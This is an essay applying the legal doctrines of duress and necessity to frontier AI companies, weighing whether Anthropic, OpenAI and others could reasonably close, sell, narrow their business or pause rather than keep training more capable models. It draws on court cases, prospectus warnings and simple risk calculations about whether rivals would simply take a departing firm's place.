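# Whether frontier AI firms have a reasonable alternative: pausing, selling, merging, narrowing or closing

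## AI firms and the excuse of pressure

A small number of companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and the people who run some of them say that such systems could cause a catastrophe, possibly one that humanity would not survive. When critics ask why they keep building them, they tend to cite pressure, saying that the company has to survive in an expensive and crowded market or that someone less careful will get there first. In criminal law and moral philosophy, a person who does wrong under severe pressure can sometimes escape blame, but usually only if they had no reasonable alternative. Whether an AI company can claim this excuse depends on whether it could reasonably do something else, such as close, sell itself to a more careful owner, rely on less advanced products, or pause, alone or with its competitors.

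Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. One of them, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed the prospectus for its first public sale of shares on 26 October 2026. US law required it to tell buyers what could go wrong. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risks in the filing, compared with 38 in that of a competitor, SpaceX. Many are the usual worries about staff and regulators. But Anthropic also warned that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if its makers do not develop and run it with appropriate safeguards (quoted in ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). An existential risk is one that threatens human extinction or something about as final. The company conceded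 that its safeguards "are incomplete".

In the same document, Anthropic told investors that its success depends in large part on developing the best frontier models. It also admitted that the capabilities of those models might then grow faster than the safety measures meant to go with them (Mills, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, 2026). Investors were not put off, and the sale raised $81.3 billion, with shares beginning to trade on 19 November (Direct Message News, *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"*, 2026).

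A risk factor is limited evidence of what a company believes. Companies have every reason to list remote dangers, since shareholders can sue over an omitted risk but hardly ever over an overstated one. The sentence in Anthropic's prospectus is also conditional and vague about who holds the view, with only "concerns have been raised" inside and outside the organisation. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz criticised this in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), observing that existential risk comes up only briefly and in the passive voice, and judging that the company was playing the danger down quite a lot. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has been blunter elsewhere. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that he puts the probability of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%. So the warning in the prospectus matches something Amodei believes,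 however lawyers may have changed its wording.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has issued similar warnings. In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), it described the risks of superintelligent systems, which would be far more capable than people, as "potentially catastrophic", and said that nobody should deploy such systems without being able to control them. Ten months later, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind* that no laboratory had solved alignment (getting an AI to try to do the right thing by human standards) and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He also wrote that OpenAI was steering its research towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors, because he believed this was the only way to remain at the frontier.

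In June, Stan (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* that within about two weeks both companies had published warnings about the speed of AI development, released their most powerful models yet and filed confidential papers to go public. The tension is hard to miss, as she found, but it need not be hypocrisy. Someone can believe that a technology is dangerous and also that their own withdrawal would leave the world in more danger, or that withdrawal is more than anyone could fairly ask of them. Both are claims about the alternatives, which evidence can support or undermine.

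### Duress, necessity and the way out

Duress is a defence for someone who does wrong because of a threat that a person of reasonable firmness would not have resisted. Necessity is a defence for someone who does wrong to avoid a greater or unbearable harm arising from circumstances, such as a storm at sea, rather than from someone's orders. Both defences share the no-reasonable-alternative condition, which requires that the agent had no acceptable lawful way out. Lawyers have detailed tests for what makes a way out acceptable.

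Suppose a man with a gun gets into a car at a red light and orders the driver to take him to a shop he means to rob. The driver obeys. Halfway there, the gunman gets out to buy cigarettes, leaving the driver alone with the engine running, across the road from an open police station. The driver waits for him and then drives on to the robbery. The threat was real throughout, and most people would have been terrified, but the driver's defence of duress is now much weaker because he could have crossed the road to the police while the gunman was away. If the gunman had stayed in the car with the gun in his hand, the police station would not have given the driver a way out.

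Someone who offers a justification claims that the act was right, or at least permissible, in the circumstances, while someone who offers an excuse admits that the act was wrong but denies that the person who did it deserves blame. Duress is normally an excuse. Necessity can be a justification if the harm avoided was greater than the harm done, or an excuse if the harm avoided was merely more than anyone could be expected to bear.

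Applying these ideas to a corporation instead of a frightened driver takes some liberty. Training a powerful AI model is lawful, so the "wrong" here is the moral one of exposing the public to a risk of catastrophe that it never agreed to run. A company may deny that this is wrong. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, expects AI to be capable of curing most major diseases within five to ten years, and someone who thinks the benefits are worth the risk needs no excuse for pursuing them. But developers constantly bring up their rivals, which they would have no reason to do if they would be right to build even without competition.

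### The financial plea and the rival plea

Executives talk about pressure, survival and staying at the frontier, often in passing and often while promising to be careful. They rarely use the words "duress" or "necessity", so any such plea made on their behalf is a reconstruction and should stay close to what they said. Their statements contain two different claims that are easily confused.

One excuse is financial. The firm must keep building frontier AI because it will otherwise fail or lose its investors. Amodei came close to this plea in February 2026, when he said, "The pressure to survive economically, while also keeping our values, is just incredible" (Fortune, 2026). He added that the company was trying to keep its revenue growing tenfold, and the week before it had announced a $30 billion fundraising at a valuation of $380 billion. Falling short of that growth is a different threat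 from bankruptcy, and one that a person of reasonable firmness might be expected to resist. Amodei was describing a strain, however, and did not offer it as an excuse for anything.

Anthropic's prospectus gives the plea of pressure some more support. Ortutay quotes its warning that without enough computing power the company might be "unable to train models that remain competitive", and Mowshowitz reads it as also telling investors that Anthropic would lose to its rivals unless it achieved recursive self-improvement. This pressure is commercial, and a perfectly safe competitor could take Anthropic's customers as easily as a careless or wicked one.

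The rival plea is that a firm must continue because less careful developers would otherwise lead. Amodei gave a short version in an essay of September 2026, where he wrote that not building the technology deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". He called building it too fast "reckless" and described Anthropic's course as a middle way, a "race to the top" in which a company shows that careful work can also succeed commercially and so makes others compete on safety.

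In Pachocki's variant, the strongest argument he sees for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is the need to build defences against other AI. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, calls this reasoning circular because it answers the dangers of powerful AI with more powerful AI. That objection is good against a developer whose own systems are the main danger, but it is weaker if other people will build dangerous systems whatever OpenAI does, since a defence might then be worth having. So Pachocki's argument, like Amodei's, depends on a prediction about what others would do. Pachocki seems alert to how it could be abused. He writes that the need for defensive systems must not become "an excuse for recklessness", and that OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own as needed. A company that can do that is under pressure, perhaps a great deal,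 but it still has some choice.

The pleas differ chiefly in who gets hurt. Under the financial plea, the threatened harm falls on the firm, its staff and its shareholders. This plea looks most like an excuse, since the firm admits it acted wrongly but points to the pressure it faced. Under the rival plea, the harm falls on everybody, and the firm offers a justification, that it is choosing the lesser evil. Much of the public language blurs the two pleas. Staff of the leading laboratories signed a statement, printed by Clark in *Import AI 467*, about the "intense competitive pressure" on each company not to slow down alone. That phrase could cover losing customers as well as losing the lead to somebody worse. Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, likewise lists commercial, strategic and technological defeat together as consequences of slowing alone.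 A reader who fears an authoritarian state having the most powerful AI may therefore end up sympathizing with a firm that is worried about its market share.

### What frontier training is, and why it costs so much

A model like those behind Claude and ChatGPT is a very large collection of numbers that a computer combines with a user's text to work out a reply. Nobody chooses the numbers by hand. They start out more or less random. A training program gives the model a stretch of text, has it predict what comes next, measures the error, and shifts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. The program repeats this an enormous number of times. In later stages, the model attempts tasks, and the program strengthens whatever led to success. Pachocki describes the result as "grown more than designed", the product of one straightforward step that engineers repeat using a hard-to-imagine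 amount of computing power.

Compute is the main expense for frontier AI firms. Pachocki recalls that OpenAI's researchers became convinced around 2017 that larger computers kept giving better results, and the company sought far more compute than it had planned on. Other developers did the same. *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.3 billion. Developers have to order capacity before they know what they will earn from it. Mills puts Anthropic's computing commitments at $750 billion, and some of the contracts require minimum payments however little the customers buy.

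Developers therefore depend on investors, who put up money now expecting later models to earn it back, and who can lose interest. EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) that by December 2026 OpenAI had cut the sum it hoped to raise from $30 billion to at most $20 billion because demand fell short. Less than two weeks earlier, Anthropic's shares had found buyers for four times as much. The excuse of financial pressure may be much stronger for one developer than for another, and stronger in one year than the next.

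A company that stopped frontier training would still own its finished model and could keep selling access to it, but it would not develop the next one. Sales would presumably hold up until competitors offered something clearly better, while payments for reserved compute would continue to fall due. The company could shift some of that compute to serving customers and might be able to resell some of the rest.

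### The options

On paper, a frontier developer that believes its own warnings has five courses open to it besides carrying on:

1. It can wind down, which means ending the business, paying its debts, disposing of its assets and dissolving the company.
2. It can sell itself to, or merge with, a safer steward, a buyer or partner that would handle the same technology with less risk to the public.
3. It can narrow its business, giving up frontier training while it still sells its existing models or less capable products.
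4. It can pause alone, halting the training of more capable models for a fixed time or until some condition is met, whatever its competitors do.
5. It can pause together with its competitors, by agreement among the firms or under rules that governments enforce.

Amodei proposes what he calls pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth in capabilities. He says that it "does not mean halting model training". A developer can pace or pause, either alone or with others, but it loses less by pacing. The option of pacing is a problem for anyone who pleads that stopping is impossible, because even a sound excuse for not stopping may not justify going at full speed.

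The plea of pressure succeeds only if all five options fail, so a critic needs only one that holds up. The financial and rival pleas also apply to some options more than others. A sale at a good price would pay off the investors, so the financial plea has little force against it, and the firm would have to argue that no available buyer is any safer. A joint pause that really bound competitors would remove most of the rival plea, but the firm would still have bills to pay. A firm that relies on both pleas can therefore answer each proposal with whichever one fits. This is legitimate if both threats are real, since an option that avoids bankruptcy by handing the lead to someone reckless is a poor one. But the firm then has to show which threat rules out each option, and citing competition in general is not enough.

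## When an alternative counts as reasonable

Court decisions on duress and necessity suggest four questions for judging whether a firm had a reasonable alternative. Was the option open to the firm, could the firm have known of it, would it have avoided the threatened harm, and could the firm have borne the consequences? Duress and necessity have other elements, such as the imminence of the danger, but a plea can fail solely because a reasonable alternative existed.

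### Prisoners, a burglar, smugglers and a father

*United States v. Bailey* (1980), a U.S. Supreme Court case, concerned four prisoners who escaped from a jail in Washington, D.C. in August 1976 and stayed free for between one and three and a half months. They described, or tried to describe, guards who beat them and threatened to kill them, and cellblock fires that the guards left to burn. The trial judge did not let this evidence count because none of the men had turned himself in after escaping. An appeals court ordered new trials, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to two.

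Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the majority, declined to define either defence exactly, but he found that under every version, both fail if the defendant had a reasonable, legal alternative. By that he meant a chance "both to refuse to do the criminal act" and to "avoid the threatened harm". In one example from a footnote, a man who acted under a threat to kill his relatives lost the defence because he could have contacted the police. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's archived guide *Defenses -- Duress*, even an immediate threat of death does not generally excuse an escape if the prisoner had a viable alternative.

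The Court never decided whether the men were entitled to leave. Escape is a continuing offence, so they had to justify staying out as well as getting out, which required evidence of a genuine effort to surrender once the pressure on them ended. An excuse of this sort can stop applying while the conduct continues, which matters for a company whose risky conduct also goes on for months while its finances and competitors change.

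Justice Harry Blackmun dissented, but he accepted that a defendant must have lacked reasonable, less drastic alternatives. He thought the majority was naive about what a prisoner can do in practice. Bailey had sued to stop the jail's administrators from threatening his life, and he testified that guards responded to the lawsuit with more threats and a beating. Surrender would probably have returned him to the same cellblock and the same guards. Blackmun wanted a jury to decide whether the remedy formally available to Bailey was useless in practice.

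English courts treat the duty to seek help in much the same way. In *R v Hasan* (2005), the defendant, armed with a knife, had broken into a house and tried to rob the safe. He said that a violent drug dealer who boasted of three murders had ambushed him that day, threatened his family and sent an armed man to supervise, and that he had no chance to go to the police. The trial judge asked the jury, among other questions, whether Hasan could have avoided the burglary without harm coming to his family, and the jury convicted him. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction because it saw nothing to suggest that he could have taken evasive action. The House of Lords restored it because the judge had properly left that point to the jury.

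Lord Bingham's opinion made timing central. According to the Crown Prosecution Service, he said that if a defendant has no reason to expect the harm immediately or almost immediately after refusing, there is little doubt that he could have taken evasive action, such as going to the police. A defendant threatened with harm that is months away has time to find help. However, judges do not assume that the police are always an option. In *Director of Public Prosecutions v Mullally*, published by the National Archives, the court said the law expects defendants to seek police protection if that option is "realistically available".

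Canada's leading case on necessity is the Supreme Court's *R. v. Perka, Nelson, Hines and Johnson* (1984). A ship carrying marijuana from Colombia to Alaska developed mechanical trouble in bad weather and ran aground on the Canadian coast. The captain feared that it would capsize and had the cargo unloaded. Prosecutors charged the smugglers with importing drugs into Canada, and a jury acquitted them. The Supreme Court upheld an order for a new trial, partly because the judge had not dealt with whether the smugglers had a reasonable legal alternative. In the Court's view, their smuggling did not bar them from pleading necessity.

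Justice Brian Dickson explained the defence as one of moral involuntariness. The smugglers did choose to unload, but the law excuses, without approving, a choice that normal human instincts would have forced on almost anyone. To decide whether an act was involuntary in this sense, Dickson looked to "society's expectation of appropriate and normal resistance to pressure" and asked whether there was "a legal way out".

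Berger (2002), in *A Choice Among Values*, rejects this idea and argues that necessity should be a justification for people who are not morally to blame. "Involuntary" is certainly a strained word for a decision that a board reaches after weeks of legal advice. But a firm may find justification harder to establish. Justice Bertha Wilson, in her separate opinion in *Perka v The Queen*, would have allowed necessity as a justification only where the act discharged a duty that the law recognises, and no law obliges a company to stay ahead of its rivals.

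The hardest of these cases is the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Latimer* (2001). Robert Latimer killed his twelve-year-old daughter, Tracy, who had severe cerebral palsy and daily seizures and seemed to be in a great deal of pain. Her doctors wanted to operate again, which he saw as mutilation. The Court held that no reasonable jury could have accepted his plea of necessity. The judges wrote that he could have "struggled on", perhaps with a feeding tube that would have allowed stronger pain relief, or with help from the group home where Tracy had recently stayed. They accepted that he may have found this prospect unbearably sad and demanding, but it was still a reasonable legal alternative.

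Latimer's case also settled that a court asks what the defendant honestly believed about the danger and the ways out, and then whether that belief was reasonable for someone with his characteristics in his situation. Breaking the law need not have been "the last resort imaginable", so a defendant does not have to try every far-fetched scheme first. But he has no defence if he overlooks an obvious way out or rejects one merely because it is unpleasant.

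For a company, the four questions then come to this:

1. Was the option open to the firm? It must have been lawful and realistically available at the time, whether or not the firm liked it.
2. Could the firm have known of it? A competent board would look for ways out, so a firm cannot rely on ignorance of options that it never tried to find.
3. Would it have avoided the threatened harm? Refusing to do the wrong thing is only half of Rehnquist's formula.
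4. Was its cost bearable? The measure is what one can fairly expect of someone reasonably firm, given the harm that carrying on would do to others.

A single "no" is enough to eliminate an option.

### Tests for contracts and for states

While criminal courts mostly judge frightened individuals, contract law deals daily with companies under commercial pressure. Its usual starting point in the United States is section 175 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, the American Law Institute's summary of the law. Under that section, a party can cancel a contract if the other side's improper threat induced it to agree and left it no reasonable alternative. The official comment treats whether an alternative is reasonable as a practical question. Buying the same goods elsewhere counts, as does a lawsuit that would bring effective relief. Putting up with the threatened harm also counts if it would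 be only a minor annoyance.

A company met this test in *Austin Instrument v. Loral*, which New York's highest court decided in 1971. Loral was making radar sets for the US Navy and faced penalties for late delivery. Austin, which supplied some of the gears, threatened to stop delivering unless Loral paid more and gave it another order. Loral approached ten other manufacturers, found none that could deliver in time, and gave in. This search allowed Loral to prove that it had no alternative, and the court let it recover the extra money.

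The test is stricter for states. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, adopted its articles on state responsibility in 2001. Under Article 25, a state can plead necessity for breaking an international obligation only if the breach was the "only way" to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril. According to the commentary, the plea fails if other lawful means were available, including joint action with other states, even if they cost more or were less convenient.

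Argentina tested this standard after its economy collapsed in 2001. It had promised foreign investors in its gas industry that the companies could calculate their charges in dollars, but during the crisis it converted those charges into much weaker pesos. Two American investors, CMS and LG&E, brought separate claims over the same measures. The CMS tribunal ruled in 2005 that Argentina had to pay $133 million. Economists had proposed several other policies, such as adopting the dollar outright or subsidising the people worst affected. The existence of these alternatives was enough for the arbitrators to find that Argentina's response was not the only one available, so they did not say which would have been best.

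The LG&E tribunal reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2006, although one arbitrator, Francisco Rezek, sat on both tribunals. It excused Argentina for about seventeen months, relying mainly on an emergency clause in the investment treaty but finding support in Article 25. The arbitrators said Argentina could have drafted its recovery plan in various ways, but it needed some plan that covered the whole economy and dealt with utility charges.

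CMS and LG&E differ on how specifically to describe the act that had to be necessary. Under the CMS approach, almost any plea fails, since a competent economist can always think of another policy. The LG&E approach is too lenient to apply to AI companies, because a developer could truthfully say that it needed some response to competition and then present the riskiest response as the necessary one.

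Contract law can be more lenient toward a party under pressure, because the party that loses is the one that made the threat. A frontier developer under pressure is more like Argentina, since the risk it creates falls on people who never threatened it. Extra cost or inconvenience should therefore not rule an option out. But the Canadian standard of a realistic and bearable way out seems fairer than a literal "only way" test, which would require a company to try things that no sensible person would attempt.

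### Acceptable alternatives and the word "because"

Someone robbed at gunpoint has an alternative to handing over their wallet, since they could refuse and be shot. In *Coercion* (1987), the philosopher Alan Wertheimer examined American court decisions on contracts, confessions, plea bargains and other matters. He concluded that judges who say a person had "no choice" are making a moral judgement that the person had no alternative anyone could fairly expect them to accept. How frightened the person felt doesn't settle this, because people can panic over a trivial loss or stay calm at gunpoint.

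Wertheimer also held that coercion requires someone to make a wrongful threat. Investors usually have the right to take their money elsewhere, so on his account they do not coerce a company by threatening to do so, even if it would fail without their money. The company would have to appeal to its circumstances rather than claim coercion.

Serena Olsaretti's account is more favorable to that plea. In *Liberty, Desert and the Market* (2004), she argues that a choice is non-voluntary if, and only if, a person makes it because they have no acceptable alternative. She was arguing against Robert Nozick, who held that a worker who must take a miserable job or starve still chooses voluntarily as long as everybody else has acted within their rights. For Olsaretti, bad circumstances can make a choice non-voluntary even if nobody has done anything wrong. But she judges whether an alternative is acceptable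 by the person's well-being, not by what they want. A company has no well-being of its own, so the test has to be applied to the people behind it, and few of them would be left in need if the company lost its leading position in a market.

A choice is involuntary only if the person makes it because she has no acceptable alternative. In Olsaretti's example, Daisy wants to leave a city in the middle of a desert but would die on the journey, so her staying is not voluntary. Wendy lives in a city behind an electrified fence and could not get out, but she is happy there and has no wish to leave. She has no acceptable alternative to staying either, but that is not why she stays, so her staying is voluntary. Courts look for the same causal link. Under section 175 the threat must have induced the agreement, and the judge in Hasan's trial told the jury to consider first whether threats had driven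 him to act. Harry Frankfurt's well-known discussion of threats that do not move the agent also depends on this link.

A company's plea that it had no reasonable alternative can fail in two ways. The company may have had an acceptable alternative, or it may have had none but would have built the system anyway, for money, for scientific glory or out of a sincere belief in the benefits. A fair test is what the company would have done if an acceptable alternative had appeared. That can be hard to answer for an organisation, because its finance director and chief scientist may have voted for the same project for different reasons.

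### Escaping the harm and enduring it

Under the financial plea, closing causes the threatened harm, which is the failure of the business. The most common reply to a company that claims to be trapped, that it could always close, is therefore too hasty. An orderly winding-down is kinder than a bankruptcy, since creditors get paid and staff get notice, but the business still fails. Closing lets the company refuse the act but not avoid the harm, and Rehnquist's formula requires both.

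That does not mean the company is excused, because the law sometimes expects people to endure a harm. In the smugglers' case, Dickson said that people must bear the harm they face if they would inflict a greater one by avoiding it. He gave the example of a person who blows up a city to avoid a broken finger. The course that the Canadian judges called an alternative for Latimer also involved some endurance, since Tracy's pain would have continued, though with better treatment. It would only partly meet Rehnquist's formula.

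Closing would not let the firm avoid the harm, so the question becomes whether the firm ought to bear it. The traditional defence of duress covered threats of death or serious injury, which suggests that the law expected people to bear lesser harms. When a company fails, its investors lose money they chose to risk and its employees lose their jobs. These losses are real, but firms in other industries suffer them every week, and no one thinks those firms would have been justified in endangering the public to prevent them. Anyone who accepts that continued frontier training carries a serious risk of catastrophe will find it hard to argue that the company's survival matters more.

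The other options are different, because a sale, a narrower business or a pause might keep the company solvent or at least repay its investors. Under the financial plea, the firm has to show that each of these would also lead to failure or be hardly better than failure. Whether it can do so depends heavily on how it describes the harm. There may be several ways to avoid insolvency, but if the harm is "losing our place at the frontier", then narrowing the business would itself be that harm, and a sale or a long pause might be too. A firm could rule out every alternative this way, so the harm it describes should be serious enough to excuse something, which losing first place in a market is not.

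The argument that a firm must continue because of its rivals concerns harm to the public. Closing would not necessarily mean accepting that harm, since it might reduce the danger, leave it unchanged or increase it. Whether closing is a reasonable alternative depends on whether it would leave the public worse off.

Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is *q* if the firm carries on and *r* if it takes the option instead. The firm can reject the option only if *r* is greater than *q*, not merely because *r* is above zero, since *q* is above zero too. With invented figures, if carrying on means a 10% risk, the firm can reject stopping at a 12% risk but not at 9%, however alarming 9% may be. The true value of *r* depends heavily on whether others would do whatever the firm stopped doing, as the replacement argument claims.

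American necessity law has a similar requirement. Schwartz, writing in the University of Chicago Law Review, quotes a test under which defendants must reasonably have expected a direct causal link between their conduct and the harm they meant to prevent. A developer that claimed necessity because of a dangerous rival would have to explain how training its own next model makes a catastrophe less likely. Showing that the rival is dangerous would not be enough, because the rival may be just as dangerous if the developer competes with it.

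The firm also has to compare carrying on with the best realistic version of the option. It could leave quietly or publish its safety research and tell governments what it knows as it leaves, and *r* may differ between the two. As a counterpart to the duty to go to the police, a firm threatened by a reckless rival can ask the authorities to restrain that rival. Its argument that they would not or could not help is much stronger if it has asked. Blackmun's warning still applies, since a government may be no more help to a developer than the jail's administrators were to Bailey.

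The firm's own losses matter less under this plea. If an option leaves the public no worse off, those losses are no reason to reject it on the public's behalf. The firm can still cite them, but it is then making the financial plea and must meet that plea's standard.

### An investor and a June deadline

Imagine an AI company with enough cash to last until December. An investor has promised it $5 billion but will withdraw unless the company releases its new model by the end of June. The company's testers have found that the model sometimes gives useful help with making a dangerous pathogen, and they expect to fix this by October. The board releases the model in June and later says it had no alternative. Critics reply that it could have given up the investment and waited until October.

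The board could have waited, because it controlled the release date and no contract or law required it to release then. The investor could leave in June, but the company would not have run out of money for another six months, so the harm was far from immediate in Lord Bingham's terms.

Whether the board could have known of a way to survive the delay depends on what it did in the spring. If the directors had approached ten other investors and all had refused, they would be in Loral's position, and a court would probably think their belief reasonable even if an eleventh investor had been willing. If they had approached no one, they could not argue that everyone would have refused.

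The harm to avoid is the company's failure in December, and losing this investor is only a step towards it. Suppose another fund would have invested enough money in July, at half the valuation. Waiting would then have saved the company. The founders would have owned less of it, the staff's shares would have lost value, and some employees might have lost their jobs. But a person of reasonable firmness could bear those losses to keep instructions for a pathogen out of circulation.

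Now suppose the company could not have raised money elsewhere on any terms. Waiting would probably have bankrupted it, so the critics would be asking it to accept that harm rather than avoid it. That strengthens the board's position, but the board must still explain why it could not have blocked the dangerous answers, released the model only to vetted customers, or asked the investor for four more months. If those options would also have failed, the board would have to argue that one company's survival justified or excused giving strangers those answers, and few people outside the company would agree.

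The board might instead argue that the investor would have given the $5 billion to a competitor with no testers. A cheaper investment from another fund would not resolve this concern, because the original investor's money could still go to the competitor. The board would have to show that the competitor, with that money, would have put the public in more danger than the firm's own June release did, and that warning the authorities about both models would not have helped.

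Two further facts could defeat the plea. If the minutes show that the board chose the June date in January, to get ahead of a competitor's launch and before the investor had demanded anything, then the threat did not cause the decision. If new funding arrived in August, the pressure ended then. A company that kept selling the unrepaired model through September would be like the prisoners who stayed out after the danger had passed, and would need a new excuse for September.

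## Whether a firm that leaves is simply replaced

According to the replacement argument, a firm that leaves changes nothing, or makes things worse, because others would do what it stops doing. A board relies on this argument when it refuses to stop because a competitor would fill the gap. The argument weakens the case for closing, narrowing the business or pausing alone, since each gives the firm's rivals an advantage.

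A careful defender of the firm would argue that several rivals are close behind, take less care, and would soon develop whatever capabilities the firm declined to develop. Those capabilities would be more dangerous in the rivals' hands, and the firm's customers, computing contracts and engineers would go to them. The firm would also lose its influence over industry norms and legislation, because governments and other companies listen most to the people who build the systems. On this argument, the public would face the same danger a little later, or a greater one, so leaving would not avoid the threatened harm.

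Each of these claims could be false while the others are true. If the rivals are close but just as careful, leaving does the public little harm. If they are careless but years behind, leaving delays the danger by years. A firm might even gain influence by leaving, since lawmakers may pay more attention to a company that gives up billions of dollars over the danger of its product than to one that keeps selling it.

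### Amodei's race to the top

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives the fullest defence of taking part. Amodei argues that the chance of disaster depends on how developers build AI, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll, so a careful company can make everyone's AI safer than it would be if that company did not exist. Other developers can adopt the safety techniques it publishes, and they have to match its good practices to compete for staff. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. He reports that after a few recruits have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice.

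Amodei's case for a "race to the top" depends on influence, which a company can have without winning. He says it does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he believes the leading company has the most influence, and he admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall, though the evidence is largely his own account of hiring and of occasions when the company gave up revenue. He also notes that Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and that a White House accord later advocated similar steps for the whole industry. One would expect that sequence if Anthropic had influence, but the White House may have had other reasons.

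Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is running two races, one towards better practices and one towards superintelligence, and drawing others into both. He considers this a poor bargain because he thinks even the best current practices are woefully inadequate. He also notes Amodei's concession that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company in second place. If so, the need for influence is a weak reason to be first but a better reason not to leave altogether, since a company with no frontier model has no frontier practices for others to copy, and few recruits would be choosing between it and OpenAI.

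If the race to the top works, it also weakens the replacement argument, because the more careful rivals become, the less it matters if one of them takes the firm's place. The firm can answer that its rivals would slip back once it stopped competing with them for staff and customers. That may be true, but then the improvements it claims credit for are shallow.

### Adding up the risk

Suppose that one developer will be the first to build a system powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, and that the danger then depends on how careful that developer has been. The overall risk is the sum, over all developers, of the chance that each one leads multiplied by the risk if it does:

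overall risk = (chance A leads × risk if A leads) + (chance B leads × risk if B leads) + …

Suppose a firm has a 40% chance of leading, with a 5% risk of catastrophe if it does, and its rivals have a 60% chance between them, with a 15% risk if one of them leads. The overall risk is (0.4 × 5%) + (0.6 × 15%) = 11%. If the firm leaves and the rivals behave exactly as before, one of them is certain to lead and the risk rises to 15%. Leaving lowers the overall risk only if it causes the rivals' risk to fall below 11%.

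That is a fall of more than four percentage points, and the same calculation gives the threshold for any firm. Let *p* be the firm's chance of leading, *f* the risk if it leads and *o* the risk if a rival does. The overall risk while the firm stays is *pf* + (1 − *p*)*o*, which equals *o* − *p*(*o* − *f*). Leaving reduces the risk only if it lowers the rivals' risk by more than *p*(*o* − *f*), which is the firm's chance of leading times the difference between the rivals' risk and its own. If the firm had a 10% chance of leading and the other figures were the same, its departure would need to lower the rivals' risk by just over one point. If the firm is no more careful than its rivals, any reduction in their risk is enough.

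A firm's departure would probably change the risk its rivals pose. Developers cut corners partly because they can see a competitor catching up, so with one fewer competitor, the remaining companies might test their models for longer. They would also have less to copy. SemiAnalysis, an AI industry research firm, describes a cycle in which one laboratory jumps ahead and the others catch up by working out what it did and reproducing it. In its comparison, openly available models took half as long to catch up with each new generation as with the one before. A leader that left would no longer produce advances for others to copy, although its closest competitors still would.

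Staff who move from the departing firm to its rivals could raise or lower the rivals' risk. Safety researchers might make a rival more careful, while engineers who specialise in training would mostly make it faster. The political effect might be larger. If a leading developer's departure persuaded a government to impose rules that cut the rivals' risk from 15% to 10%, the public would be safer than if the firm had stayed, even though the firm was three times as careful as its rivals. If the departure removed the only company lobbying for such rules, the risk might instead rise above 15%.

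The effect of leaving also depends on who inherits the lead. Suppose the 15% is an average of two equally placed rivals, one with a 10% risk and the other with a 20% risk. If the more careful rival picks up all of the leaver's 40% chance, the overall risk rises from 11% to 13%, but if the less careful one does, it rises to 17%. A firm that warns about the worst developer has to explain why that developer, rather than the next one in line, would take its place.

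The formula also favours staying because it assumes that only the leader's system can cause a catastrophe. Suppose the firm and one rival both build dangerous systems, with independent risks of 5% and 15%. The chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 1 − (0.95 × 0.85), or about 19%. If the firm leaves, the risk falls to 15% even if the rival changes nothing. The firm might reply that its system would protect people from the rival's, and Amodei thinks well-built AI will be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or misuse. But the firm would need evidence that this protection would work.

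### How close the rivals are

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, combines tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into a single score. On 27 October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 57, and Google's best model had 50. Three weeks later, according to the company's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), OpenAI and Google both had models that scored higher than Opus 5.5. Anthropic still led only because it had released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 65. If Anthropic had stopped in late October, two competitors would have passed it before the end of November. These scores cover only released models, and unreleased models may rank differently.

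Chinese developers are further back. In early December, the Chinese AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026) wrote in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (roughly, "Why are US models ahead again?") that the top ten on the same index no longer included a Chinese model. The highest-ranked Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was twelfth with 47 points. It had ranked fourth before Artificial Analysis revised the index to include harder tests and more private ones. The revision also widened the gap between the best model overall and the best open-weight model, which anyone can download, from 3 points to 12. The wider gap is probably more accurate, because developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to public questions.

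By most estimates, Chinese models trail American ones by somewhat more than half a year. Epoch AI, a research group, finds an average lag of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, reached similar results. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June 2026, was about as capable as an OpenAI model from December 2025. CAISI put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind.

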